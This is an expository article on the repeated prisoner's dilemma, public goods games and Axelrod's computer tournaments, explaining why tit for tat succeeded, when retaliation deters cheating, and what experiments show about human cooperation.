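# Axelrod's Tournaments, Retaliation and the Persistence of Cooperative Norms

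## The prisoner's dilemma, repeated play and free riding

People, firms, states and animals often face situations in which all of them would gain from cooperating, but each would gain more by leaving the cooperating to others. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model of this situation, the prisoner's dilemma. Since the 1950s economists, biologists and political scientists have used it to study how cooperation starts among self-interested parties and what sustains it. The best-known answer came from two tournaments that Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, ran in 1980, in which computer programs played the game against one another for many rounds. The winner both times was tit for tat, a very short program that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Between two players who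 are likely enough to meet again, this kind of retaliation can make cheating worse for the cheater than cooperating. The tactic works less well in larger groups, where cooperation seems to depend on norms and on people who are willing to enforce them.

### A single round

The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story that the mathematician Albert Tucker told to psychologists. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same bargain. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get out early. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only convict them on a minor charge. Each prisoner is better off confessing, whatever the accomplice does. So both confess and end up worse off than if they had both stayed silent.

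The game has two players who each choose, at the same time, to cooperate (stay silent) or defect (confess). Each player receives one of four payoffs: the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, or the sucker's payoff S for cooperating with a defector. Axelrod set them at 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each cell below, the first player's payoff comes first.

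| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 (R, R) | 0, 5 (S, T) |
| First player defects | 5, 0 (T, S) | 1, 1 (P, P) |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma because its payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. If the second player cooperates, the first gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection gives the higher payoff in both cases, so game theorists say it dominates cooperation. The argument is hard to escape because it requires few assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that a player does not have to guess what the other will do, or even know the other's payoffs. Promises to cooperate don't change the result, since breaking one still gives a higher payoff than keeping it.

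When the players meet repeatedly, a second condition matters, that 2R > T + S. Axelrod's payoffs satisfy it, since 6 is greater than 5. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would each average 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 they get from steady cooperation. If T were 7, taking turns would bring each player an average of 3.5, and mutual cooperation would no longer be the pair's best outcome.

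The prisoner's dilemma can also arise outside crime. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of Bill and Rose, who each own a cap and would prefer the other's. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, they get 3 each by swapping and 1 each by keeping what they have. Someone who takes the other's cap and keeps their own gets 4, leaving the other with 0. These payoffs have the same ordering as in the prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that ordinary trade contains one wherever one side could take the goods without paying.

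The usual prediction for a game is its Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, define this as a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by departing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A player who leaves it by cooperating drops from 1 to 0, whereas a player who leaves mutual cooperation by defecting rises from 3 to 5. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator does better by switching to defection. Equilibrium here means only that the outcome is stable, and both players would trade this one for mutual cooperation if someone could enforce it.

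### Playing again

When the same two players meet repeatedly, a defection in one round can affect later rounds. A strategy for the repeated game is therefore a complete rule that fixes the first move and a reply to every possible history of play. Tit for tat is such a rule. If the other player defects only in the second of four rounds, tit for tat defects only in the third. Each player ends with 11 points, one fewer than if both had cooperated throughout.

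Tit for tat is one of a great many possible strategies. A two-round game has 32, because a player must choose a first move and then a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the first round. With three rounds, there are more than two million.

In theory, repeating the game is not enough to produce cooperation. Suppose both players know that they will play exactly one hundred rounds. In the last round there are no later rounds to consider, so both defect. Nothing that happens in round 99 can then affect round 100, so both defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In early 1950, thirty years before Axelrod's tournaments, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play a hundred rounds. The two men did not defect in every round, although the theory predicted that they would. Nash,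 who commented on a draft of their report, objected that nobody should expect people to reason backwards through a hundred moves. He also saw that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the game has no known end.

Theorists mostly work with that second kind. They give the game a continuation probability, w, which is the chance after each round that there will be another. With w = 0.9, a match goes on for at least two more rounds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and its expected length is 1/(1 − w), or ten rounds. Two players who always cooperate can then expect 30 points each, and two who always defect can expect 10. No round is certain to be the last, so the backward argument cannot start. Nash had already noticed that a fixed chance of stopping works mathematically like a fixed rate of interest, which makes later payoffs count for less than earlier ones. A low w can thus stand for players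 who will probably never meet again or who care little about the future. How high w must be before a player gains nothing by defecting against a retaliator depends on the four payoffs.

Nash equilibrium applies to players who choose their strategies. Biologists needed a notion that also works for animals, which inherit theirs, and the one they developed also suits people who copy whatever seems to be doing well. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. Suppose members of a large population meet at random and play a single round. If everyone defects, each player earns 1, and a rare cooperator, who meets almost nobody but defectors, earns 0 and leaves fewer offspring or imitators. If everyone cooperates, each player earns 3, but a rare defector earns 5 and spreads. So in one-round play defection is evolutionarily stable and cooperation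 is not, even though a population of cooperators earns three times as much. Repeated play makes the test much harder to carry out, because a candidate strategy has to resist every other rule in that enormous list.

In 1971, the biologist Robert Trivers applied the idea of repeated play to the study of animals in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*. He argued that natural selection can favour costly help between unrelated individuals if they are likely to need each other again and if helpers stop helping those who do not return the favour.

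### From pairs to groups

Much of the cooperation that people care about involves more than two parties. The standard model for it is the public goods game, in which each contribution benefits everyone but costs the contributor more than it returns to them. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used a version with four players. Each receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, whether they contributed or not. In effect the experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and split it equally. A player who contributes g tokens therefore earns

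20 − g + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

If players either give everything or give nothing, five situations can arise:

| Number who contribute | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A player who contributes 20 tokens gets 8 back, a net loss of 12. This holds whatever the other three do, so giving nothing is the dominant strategy, as defection is in the two-player game. But the same contribution also gives each of the other three players 8 tokens, so the group as a whole gains 12. A free rider takes the shared benefit and leaves the contributing to others. Here, the free rider earns 44 tokens while the other three earn 24 each.

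A larger group strengthens the incentive to free ride if the multiplier stays the same. In a group of sixteen, each member receives a sixteenth of the multiplied pot, and someone who contributes 20 tokens gets back only 2 of them.

In the game, free riding gains a player 12 tokens however many others contribute. The economists Brennan and Brooks, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think this is unrealistic. The tenth contribution to a flood wall may matter far less than the first, in which case the temptation to free ride grows as more people cooperate. Other goods need a minimum number of contributors. If a lifeboat needs six rowers and has five, the sixth person gains by rowing, so free riding is no longer the dominant strategy. Experimenters have still used the simple version heavily because it isolates the problem that the other versions share.

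Fisheries, forests, pastures and groundwater pose a related problem. In *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom (2009) classifies goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and how far one person's use reduces what is left for others. National defence and weather forecasts are public goods, because it is hard to exclude anyone and one person's use takes nothing from anyone else's. It is just as hard to keep people out of a common-pool resource such as a fishery, but each fish one person catches leaves fewer for the others.

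People who share a commons are tempted to take too much, whereas players in a public goods game are tempted to give too little. Suppose four herders share a pasture, and one more cow earns its owner 10 but does 16 worth of damage to the grazing, which all four bear equally. The owner gains 10 and loses 4, ending up 6 ahead. The other three lose 12 between them, so the group is 6 worse off, yet each herder has the same incentive to add a cow. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this reasoning famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons.

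A commons differs from a public goods game in two further ways. First, overuse can do lasting harm. Ostrom, in *Reformulating the Commons*, distinguishes the stock, such as the fish in a lake, from the flow of units that people take out of it. Heavy enough fishing destroys the stock, whereas a bad round in a public goods game leaves no such damage. Second, full cooperation cannot mean that nobody takes anything, because herders need to use their pasture. They have to agree on how much each may take, and somebody has to notice who takes more.

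### Why retaliation misfires in a group

When there are only two players, withholding cooperation punishes only the defector. A defector who was earning 5 against a cooperator earns 1 once the cooperator starts defecting too.

In the earlier group of four, the free rider has 44 and the three contributors have 24 each. If one contributor retaliates in the only way the basic game allows, by contributing nothing, the free rider falls from 44 to 36. But the two remaining contributors also lose 8 each, falling from 24 to 16. They did nothing wrong, yet they bear two thirds of the losses and end up worse off than if nobody had contributed, when they would have had 20. The retaliator rises from 24 to 36, so nobody could tell from the contributions and payoffs alone whether the retaliator was punishing a free rider or free riding.

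When a contributor stops giving in protest at a free rider, the other contributors may not be able to tell the protest from free riding. In the basic version of their game, Fehr and Gächter told players only the group's total contribution. Two loyal contributors who see it drop from 60 tokens to 40 cannot know whether the cause is a protest or a second free rider. If they also stop giving, the total falls to zero and all four players earn 20 tokens. The original free rider then earns much less than before, but no less than anyone else. In the group of sixteen, such retaliation is close to useless, because one contributor who stops giving reduces a lone free rider's earnings by 2 tokens and the combined earnings of the fourteen other contributors by 28.

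A group therefore needs a way to punish a cheat without punishing everyone else. Much of what people call norms serves this purpose. A norm is a rule of conduct that the members of a group expect one another to follow, and that carries some penalty for breaking it, even if only a telling-off. Bendor and Swistak's *The Evolution of Norms* treats the penalty as essential, holding that a rule binds nobody if breaking it never leads to punishment of any kind. By that standard, even a widely shared habit is not a norm if nobody is punished for departing from it.

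In a queue, for example, everyone gains from the order, but anyone could gain more by pushing in. Retaliating by withholding cooperation would mean pushing in too, which would only destroy the queue. During the 1979 fuel shortage, American motorists instead punished individual queue-jumpers at petrol stations by shouting at them and fighting them, and one driver who cut in was shot dead. Fehr and Gächter, who recount the episode, note that the punishers would probably never see the offender again. They took on the trouble and danger themselves, while the drivers who stayed in their cars got an orderly queue without helping to enforce it, which is second-order free riding.

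## Axelrod's two tournaments

Two players can retaliate against each other in an enormous number of ways, and the difficulty is picking a good one. Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that existing research gave a player little help with this. As he explained in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), his book on the tournaments, most experiments used people who had never seen the formal game before, and theorists tended to change the rules in ways that removed the dilemma. There is also no single best strategy, because what works depends on what the other player does. So he asked experts to write their strategies as computer programs and had the programs play one another.

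### The first tournament

Psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists submitted fourteen programs. Axelrod added a fifteenth, Random, which cooperates or defects with equal probability. Each program played every other program and a copy of itself. Each game lasted 200 rounds, which the entrants knew in advance, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to reduce the effect of chance. Two players who cooperate throughout a game get 600 points each, and two who defect throughout get 200 each.

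Tit for tat won with an average of 504.5 points a game. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto had submitted it, and at four lines it was the shortest program in the field. It was no dark horse. Most entrants had read a report of a preliminary tournament in which tit for tat came second, and many of them sent in attempts to improve on it. These are the ten best results, from the tables in Axelrod's book:

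| Rank | Entry | Nice? | Average score | Score against Downing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tit for tat | yes | 504.5 | 597 |
| 2 | Tideman and Chieruzzi | yes | 500.4 | 601 |
| 3 | Nydegger | yes | 485.5 | 158 |
| 4 | Grofman | yes | 481.9 | 309 |
| 5 | Shubik | yes | 480.7 | 271 |
| 6 | Stein and Rapoport | yes | 477.8 | 200 |
| 7 | Friedman (grim trigger) | yes | 473.4 | 207 |
| 8 | Davis | yes | 471.8 | 194 |
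| 9 | Graaskamp | no | 400.7 | 625 |
| 10 | Downing | no | 390.6 | 202 |

The other four entries scored between 282 and 328, and Random came last with 276.

The eight nice entries took the first eight places, and the lowest-scoring of them finished 71 points ahead of the highest-scoring other entry. Axelrod counted an entry as nice even if it defected first in the last couple of rounds. The nice entries did well mainly because each earned about 600 points per game against the other seven and its own copy, and these games made up more than half of the games it played. By the backward argument from a known last round, players should never cooperate, but most of the experts wrote programs that didn't follow this reasoning until the game was nearly over.

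The nice entries all scored about the same against one another, so their order depended on how they did against the other entries, above all Downing. This program, by the psychologist Leslie Downing, keeps two running estimates: how often the other player cooperates after Downing cooperates, and how often it cooperates after Downing defects. If the two are close, the other player seems unresponsive, and defecting scores best. If cooperation follows cooperation much more often than it follows defection, cooperating scores best. The idea was good, but Downing started with both estimates at one half, so it treated every opponent as unresponsive and defected in the first two rounds.

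Tit for tat and the entry by Tideman and Chieruzzi answered those defections in a way that soon moved the estimates apart, and both then had nearly 200 rounds of cooperation. The other nice entries did far worse. Grim trigger never cooperated again, so Downing had no reason to either. Nydegger's entry earned 158 points to Downing's 398, so Downing was exploiting it. Tit for tat owed its first place to the games against Downing, which finished tenth. Without those games, Nydegger's entry comes first with an average of about 509 points, and tit for tat comes second with about 498.

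Another entry, Joss, shows how quickly retaliation can go wrong. Joss plays tit for tat, except that one time in ten it defects after the other player has cooperated. In one game against tit for tat that Axelrod printed, the two cooperated for five rounds and Joss then slipped in a defection. Tit for tat answered it in round 7, Joss answered the answer in round 8, and they went on taking turns to defect. In round 25 Joss defected at random again, in a round when it would otherwise have cooperated. That started a second echo in the gaps left by the first, and from then on both players defected in every round. Joss finished with 241 points and tit for tat with 236, each of them far below the 600 on offer. (An honest mistake can set off the same echo.)

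Tit for two tats, a more forgiving program, defects only after two defections in a row, so it would not retaliate against an isolated defection by Joss. It would earn roughly 2.7 points a round from Joss, or close to 540 a game, compared with tit for tat's average of 225. Axelrod calculated that tit for two tats would have averaged 532 points against the field and won the tournament. He had mailed it to prospective entrants as a sample program, but nobody submitted it. Two other programs would also have beaten tit for tat. Look Ahead, which had won the preliminary tournament, would have averaged 520, and a version of Downing that began by assuming its opponents were responsive would have averaged 542.

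### The second tournament

Axelrod sent this analysis to everyone who wanted to enter a second tournament, so the entrants knew which program had won, what had gone wrong for the others, and that their rivals knew it too. Axelrod (1980) counted 62 entrants in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. They came from six countries, and most were computer hobbyists who had seen announcements in magazines. Some accounts give 63 strategies because they include Random, which Axelrod again added.

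In the second tournament, entrants did not know when a game would end. Each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so the probability of another round, w, was 0.99654, and half of all games should run past 200 rounds. Axelrod drew five lengths from this distribution beforehand (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds) and used the same five for every pair. The average was 151 rounds, over which mutual cooperation earns each player 453 points.

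Only Rapoport submitted tit for tat, although the rules allowed anyone to, and it won again with 434.7 points. Nice programs again did well, making up fourteen of the top fifteen and only one of the bottom fifteen. But tit for two tats, which the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered, came 24th. Two people entered the revised Downing and an eleven-year-old entered a close variant, and all three programs finished in the bottom half.

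A program named Tester caused much of tit for two tats' shortfall. Tester defects in the first round. If the other player ever defects, Tester cooperates once and then plays tit for tat. Otherwise, it cooperates in rounds 2 and 3 and then alternates between defecting and cooperating. Tit for two tats never retaliates, because Tester never defects twice in a row. Over ten rounds, Tester would score 40 points and tit for two tats 15. Tit for tat defects in round 2, which makes Tester switch to cooperation, and both players end with 29 points. The tournament scores closely match this calculation. Against Tester, tit for tat averaged 452 points, one short of full cooperation, while tit for two tats averaged only about 227.

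The revised Downing programs failed against Tester for a different reason. Tester cooperated a little more than half the time after they cooperated, so they calculated that they should keep cooperating. One prompt defection would have given them a much higher score, but their method treated the other player's behavior as fixed.

Tranquilizer is more gradual. It cooperates for the first one or two dozen rounds if the other player does, then defects once without provocation. If the other player doesn't retaliate, it defects more often. While its own average stays at 2.25 points a round or better, it never defects twice in a row or in more than a quarter of the rounds, so it also avoids provoking tit for two tats. At the full rate of one defection in four, Tranquilizer averages 3.5 points a round and a player that never retaliates averages 2.25. Tit for tat lost only a few points to it, averaging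 446, while tit for two tats averaged about 390.

Axelrod thinks some people concluded from his first report that they should be nice and forgiving, and others that they could take advantage of people who were. The second group hurt the first without gaining much. Tranquilizer finished 27th and Tester 46th, because the points they took from easy-going programs did not make up for the cooperation they lost when other programs retaliated. Overall, though, the entrants had learned something, and the average payoff rose from 2.10 points a round in the first tournament to 2.60 in the second.

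### Winning without outscoring anyone

Tit for tat never scored more than the other player in any of its games. Two short matches show why. In the first, it plays a program that always defects, and in the second, an alternator, which cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. Each cell gives the move (C or D) and the points it earned.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
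|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | C 0 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | 9 |
| Always-defector | D 5 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | 14 |
| | | | | | | | | | | | |
| Tit for tat | C 3 | C 0 | D 5 | C 0 | D 5 | C 0 | D 5 | C 0 | D 5 | C 0 | 23 |
| Alternator | C 3 | D 5 | C 0 | D 5 | C 0 | D 5 | C 0 | D 5 | C 0 | D 5 | 28 |

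Tit for tat loses both matches by 5 points, the most it can ever lose by. Players who make the same move earn the same amount, so a player gains 5 points on the other only by defecting while the other cooperates. Tit for tat defects once for each defection by the other player, one round later, so it can't respond to a defection in the last round. If the other player defects in that round, that player finishes 5 points ahead, as Joss did with 241 to 236. Otherwise the scores are level.

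However, a tournament adds up points instead of counting wins. Suppose these three programs play a small tournament of ten-round games, in which each program also plays a copy of itself.

| | Against tit for tat | Against always-defector | Against alternator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 23 | 62 |
| Always-defector | 14 | 10 | 30 | 54 |
| Alternator | 28 | 5 | 20 | 53 |

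Tit for tat comes first without outscoring any opponent head-to-head, because it earns 30 points playing its copy. Without the games between copies, it comes last with 32 points, behind the alternator with 33 and the always-defector with 44. So tit for tat needs cooperative opponents to do well. Axelrod's first tournament included seven other nice programs, and in the second, 39 of the 62 entries were nice, including tit for tat.

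### Simulated generations

A program can also do well in a tournament by feeding on weak opponents that nobody would enter twice. To find out which programs depended on such opponents, Axelrod simulated a long series of further tournaments in which successful programs became more common. He needed no new games for this, because the second tournament had already shown what every program earns against every other. The procedure goes like this:

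1. Give every program the same share of the population.
2. Work out each program's average score, weighting its result against each opponent by that opponent's current share.
3. Multiply each program's share by its average score, then scale all the shares so that they again add up to one.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new shares.

A program's new share equals its old share multiplied by its average score and divided by the population's average score. A higher score brings more offspring or imitators.

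A small population shows what this does to an exploiter. Let it contain equal numbers of tit for tat, always-defectors and always-cooperators, who play ten-round games. In the first generation tit for tat averages 23 points, always-defectors 24.7 and always-cooperators 20. Always-defectors do best because they take 50 points from every always-cooperator they meet, and so their share grows. The later shares follow from repeating the steps:

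| Generation | Tit for tat | Always-defectors | Always-cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| 15 | 81% | 5% | 14% |

As the always-cooperators dwindle, the always-defectors more often meet tit-for-tat players, earning 14 points, or each other, earning 10. Tit-for-tat players still get 30 whenever they meet one another. By the fourth generation they are earning more than the always-defectors, whose share peaks soon afterwards and then collapses.

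The same thing happened to Harrington in Axelrod's simulation, but far more slowly. This program, written by Paul Harrington, came eighth in the second tournament and was the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice. It mostly plays tit for tat, but it defects in round 37 and then at random with a rising probability, unless the other player retaliates at once. Its share grew for about two hundred generations, as did those of the best nice programs. By then the programs that tolerated its defections were dying out. By the thousandth generation Harrington had vanished, while tit for tat had the largest share and was still growing faster than any other program.

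This is strong evidence against strategies that depend on exploiting weaker ones, but it applies only to the programs people had submitted. Axelrod called the simulation ecological rather than evolutionary because it changes how common those programs are without introducing new ones. It therefore cannot show whether a population playing tit for tat would hold out against a strategy nobody had thought of.

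### Axelrod's lessons

Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties. It is nice, it is provocable (it retaliates promptly after a defection), it is forgiving once it has retaliated, and it is clear, so other players can work out how to deal with it. He also advised against envying the other player's score.

The case for being nice is the strongest of these, since nice programs ranked at the top in both tournaments. In the second, the correlation between being nice and scoring well was 0.58. The advantage of being nice still depends on which other programs are playing, as the three-program example shows.

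Provocability and forgiveness conflict, and the best balance between them differed between the two tournaments. In the first, the programs were too harsh. Grim trigger came seventh of the eight nice entries (Axelrod's text calls it the lowest, but his table puts it just ahead of Davis), and tit for two tats would have won. In the second, held a few months later, Tester and Tranquilizer exploited the same leniency. Axelrod concluded that the right amount of forgiveness depends on whether the greater danger is endless mutual retaliation or exploitation, and that answering one defection with one defection is a sensible middle course. That seems reasonable, but he based it on only two fields of opponents, the second of which was a reaction to the first.

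The evidence that clarity helps is weaker. Axelrod argues that a very complicated program looks random to other players, who have no reason to cooperate if its moves seem unrelated to their own. Some complicated entries did fail this way. But program length did not predict success in either tournament. Although tit for tat was the shortest entry both times, short programs in general did no better than long ones.

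Axelrod warned against envy. He often had his students play the game for several dozen rounds, telling them to imagine getting a dollar a point and to ignore whether the other player was ahead. Even so, sooner or later one player defected to get ahead, the other defected to avoid falling behind, and both ended up with less than they could have had. Axelrod advised players to compare their score with how well someone else could have done against the same opponent, rather than with the opponent's score. This advice assumes that points are worth having for their own sake. Behr, whose 1981 re-scoring of the first tournament Axelrod discusses in a note, pointed out that in some settings people care about being ahead. Axelrod replied that they are then playing a different game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and constant defection is the best strategy.

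Tit for tat won both tournaments, but the second only narrowly, with 434.7 points to 433.9 for Danny Champion's entry. Axelrod checked whether a different mix of opponents would have changed the result. He found five programs whose games against an entry predicted almost all of its overall score. He treated each as the representative of a bloc of similar opponents, and added a sixth bloc for whatever the five left unexplained. He then recalculated the tournament six times, each time making a different bloc five times as large. Tit for tat won five of the six recalculations. In the other, which was full of opponents that were slow to recognize an exploiter, the winner was a program that had finished 49th in the actual tournament.

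These checks show that tit for tat's win was not a fluke of that particular field, but all six variants still relied on the programs people happened to submit in 1980. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reports that in a far larger tournament decades later, tit for tat did not win and the best of Axelrod's second-round entries came 16th. Axelrod never claimed that tit for tat was the best strategy everywhere.

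Both tournaments also used long games. If a program defected against tit for tat in round 1, there were usually a hundred or more rounds left in which retaliation could lower its score, compared with one or two in a game of two or three rounds.

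## When retaliation makes cheating unprofitable

Cheating a retaliator is unprofitable if w, the probability of another round, is high enough. Axelrod's payoffs determine the exact threshold.

### How likely the next round must be

Suppose the other player uses grim trigger. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round, and a match lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so the expected total is 3/(1 − w). A player who defects at once earns 5 in the first round. After that grim trigger never cooperates again, and the best the cheat can do is to keep defecting for 1 point a round. The expected number of rounds after the first is w/(1 − w). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as cheating if

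3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, or w ≥ 1/2. For any payoffs, the condition is w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The cheat gains 2 points immediately but loses 2 in every later round, so an average of one later round is just enough to cancel the gain. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change the condition, because the same calculation applies from whichever round the cheat picks.

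Tit for tat punishes a permanent defector just as hard, but it also lets a cheat make amends. A player can defect once, gaining 2, and then cooperate while tit for tat retaliates, earning 0 in that round instead of 3. The two then return to mutual cooperation. The cheat loses the 3 points only if the next round takes place, so cheating this way is profitable whenever 2 is more than 3w. Tit for tat deters it only if w is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3. A player who gains by doing this once also gains by doing it repeatedly, defecting in odd rounds and cooperating in even ones, for an expected total of 5/(1 − w²).

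These are the expected totals against tit for tat:

| w | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

No strategy does better against tit for tat than the best of these three. Tit for tat remembers only one move, so the other player is always in one of two positions, facing either a cooperation or a defection, and has no reason to act differently when the same position comes up again. In Axelrod's second tournament, w exceeded 0.99, well above both thresholds.

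### Why a known last round spoils the threat

These sums assume that another round is always possible. If both players know which round is the last, the argument that game theorists call backward induction applies. Two grim-trigger players who know they will play exactly ten rounds earn 30 points each if both cooperate to the end, but either could earn 32 by defecting in round 10. If both plan to do that, they earn 28 each, and either could get 30 by defecting from round 9. If both defect from round 9, they earn 26 each. Whoever first starts defecting a round earlier gains 2 points, but once the other follows, both are 2 points worse off than before. The steps end with defection in every round and 10 points each. The same reasoning works if the length is uncertain but both players know that the match cannot go beyond some limit, such as a hundred rounds.

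The argument for defecting from the first round works only if each player expects the other to follow it all the way. Someone who expects the other to play grim trigger to the end does best by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting only in the tenth and last. A little doubt about whether the other player will follow the argument can therefore make early cooperation sensible, even when both players know when the game ends.

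### Many equilibria, and threats that nobody would carry out

A high w makes cooperation possible but not certain. A player who cooperates with a permanent defector loses a point each time, so permanent defection by both players is an equilibrium at every value of w. Many other outcomes are equilibria too. According to the folk theorem, if w is close enough to 1, there is an equilibrium for any pair of average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than they could secure alone. Here, anyone can secure 1 point a round by always defecting.

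Some of these equilibria are quite unfair. In one, the players repeat a three-round cycle in which both cooperate twice and then the first defects while the second cooperates. The first player averages 3.67 points a round and the second only 2. If any departure from the cycle leads to permanent defection, the second player still does better by following it when w = 0.9. Even in a round where the second player is about to earn 0, following the cycle is worth an expected 18.9 points, compared with 10 for refusing. Because repetition allows so many equilibria, the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* counts a random ending among the unsatisfactory ways around the backward argument.

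Theorists can shorten the list of equilibria by removing those that depend on empty threats. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if each player's strategy remains a best reply to the other's after every possible history, including histories the strategies would never produce. Grim trigger meets this condition when w is at least 1/2, provided that players also treat their own accidental defections as the trigger. After any defection, both players defect for ever, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

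With these payoffs, tit for tat is not subgame perfect at any w. Suppose that w = 0.9 and that Ann and Bob, both using tit for tat, have been cooperating when Ann defects once. If Bob retaliates, they fall into alternating defections and he can expect 26.3 points. If he lets it pass, cooperation continues and he can expect 30. Retaliating is his best reply only if w is at most 2/3, but deterring Ann from defecting in the first place requires w to be at least 2/3. Both conditions hold when w is exactly 2/3, but even then, after a round in which both have defected, tit for tat keeps them defecting although either would gain by cooperating once.

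Breitmoser, an economist, contrasts this failing with tit for tat's success in Axelrod's tournaments. Tit for tat could still succeed there because a computer program always retaliates when its rule says to. If Ann knows that Bob can reconsider and would rather forgive her, his threat deters her much less.

### Getting a foothold among defectors

Since permanent defection is always an equilibrium, cooperation needs some way to begin. A single tit-for-tat player cannot establish it among permanent defectors. At w = 0.9, when matches average ten rounds, the tit-for-tat player earns 9 points a match, while the defectors earn 10 against one another.

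Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton showed in a 1981 paper that a small cluster can succeed where one individual fails. Let p be the share of a newcomer's matches that are with other newcomers. Those matches earn 30 points and the rest earn 9, so the newcomers do better than the defectors if

30p + 9(1 − p) > 10.

The newcomers outscore the defectors when p, the share of newcomers' matches played with one another, is above 1/21, or just under 5%. The defectors still average about 10 because they seldom meet the few newcomers. A shorter future raises the required share, to about 11% at w = 0.75.

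This requires newcomers to meet each other more often than they would by chance. If they make up one in a thousand of a population that mixes at random, p is only about 0.1%. Relatives who live close together, or a few merchants who trade mostly among themselves, could easily reach 5%.

Clustering does not help defectors in the same way. In a population of tit-for-tat players, who earn 30 from one another, a defector earns 14 from a native and 10 from another defector. No mixture of 14 and 10 comes to 30. Cooperation can therefore spread from a small group into a population of defectors, and defectors cannot take it back by the same route. (Whether other strategies can is a harder question.)

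### How people play

Early experiments gave weak support to the idea that a longer future encourages cooperation. In 1978, Roth and Murnighan had people play one match at each value of w against a programmed opponent. As w increased from 0.105 to 0.895, cooperation in the first round rose only from 19% to 36%.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey that a journal published in 2018, trace this weak effect to inexperience. They pooled the raw data from 15 later papers, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and w. Every treatment included at least seven matches, though some people played fewer, and there was no noise. From these data they estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs:

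| | w = 0.105 | w = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|
| First match | 49% | 62% |
| Seventh match | 30% | 69% |
| Fifteenth match | 20% | 81% |

People are not very sensitive to w at first, but they learn to be. Luck in one match also affects how they play the next. After a match of fifteen rounds, a person was about six percentage points more likely to open the next match with cooperation than after a match of five. If the last partner had opened with cooperation, the increase was twelve points. The survey drew 73% of its subjects from papers that one or both of its own authors had helped to write, but it found that the main results also held in other researchers' data.

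Cooperation depends partly on whether people know when the game will end, and not only on how many rounds they expect. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó compared matches that ended at random with matches of a fixed, known length and the same expected number of rounds. People cooperated more when the ending was random, as backward induction predicts. The evidence from groups is more mixed. Lugovskyy and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, made a similar comparison in a public goods game and did not find higher contributions when the ending was random, although contributions fell more between the first and last rounds when people knew when the game would end.

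The threshold for grim trigger predicts behaviour only roughly. By the fifteenth match, 17% of people opened with cooperation in treatments where w was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium. In treatments where w was high enough, 53% did, so about half still opened with defection.

Dal Bó and Fréchette's explanation turns on the sucker's payoff. S does not appear in (T − R)/(T − P), because that sum assumes a partner who is certain to be using grim trigger. In practice nobody knows what a new partner will do, and the first cooperative move may earn S. A player can instead ask how likely the partner must be to use grim trigger, rather than always defect, before grim trigger becomes the better choice. With Axelrod's payoffs, the answers are:

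| w | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

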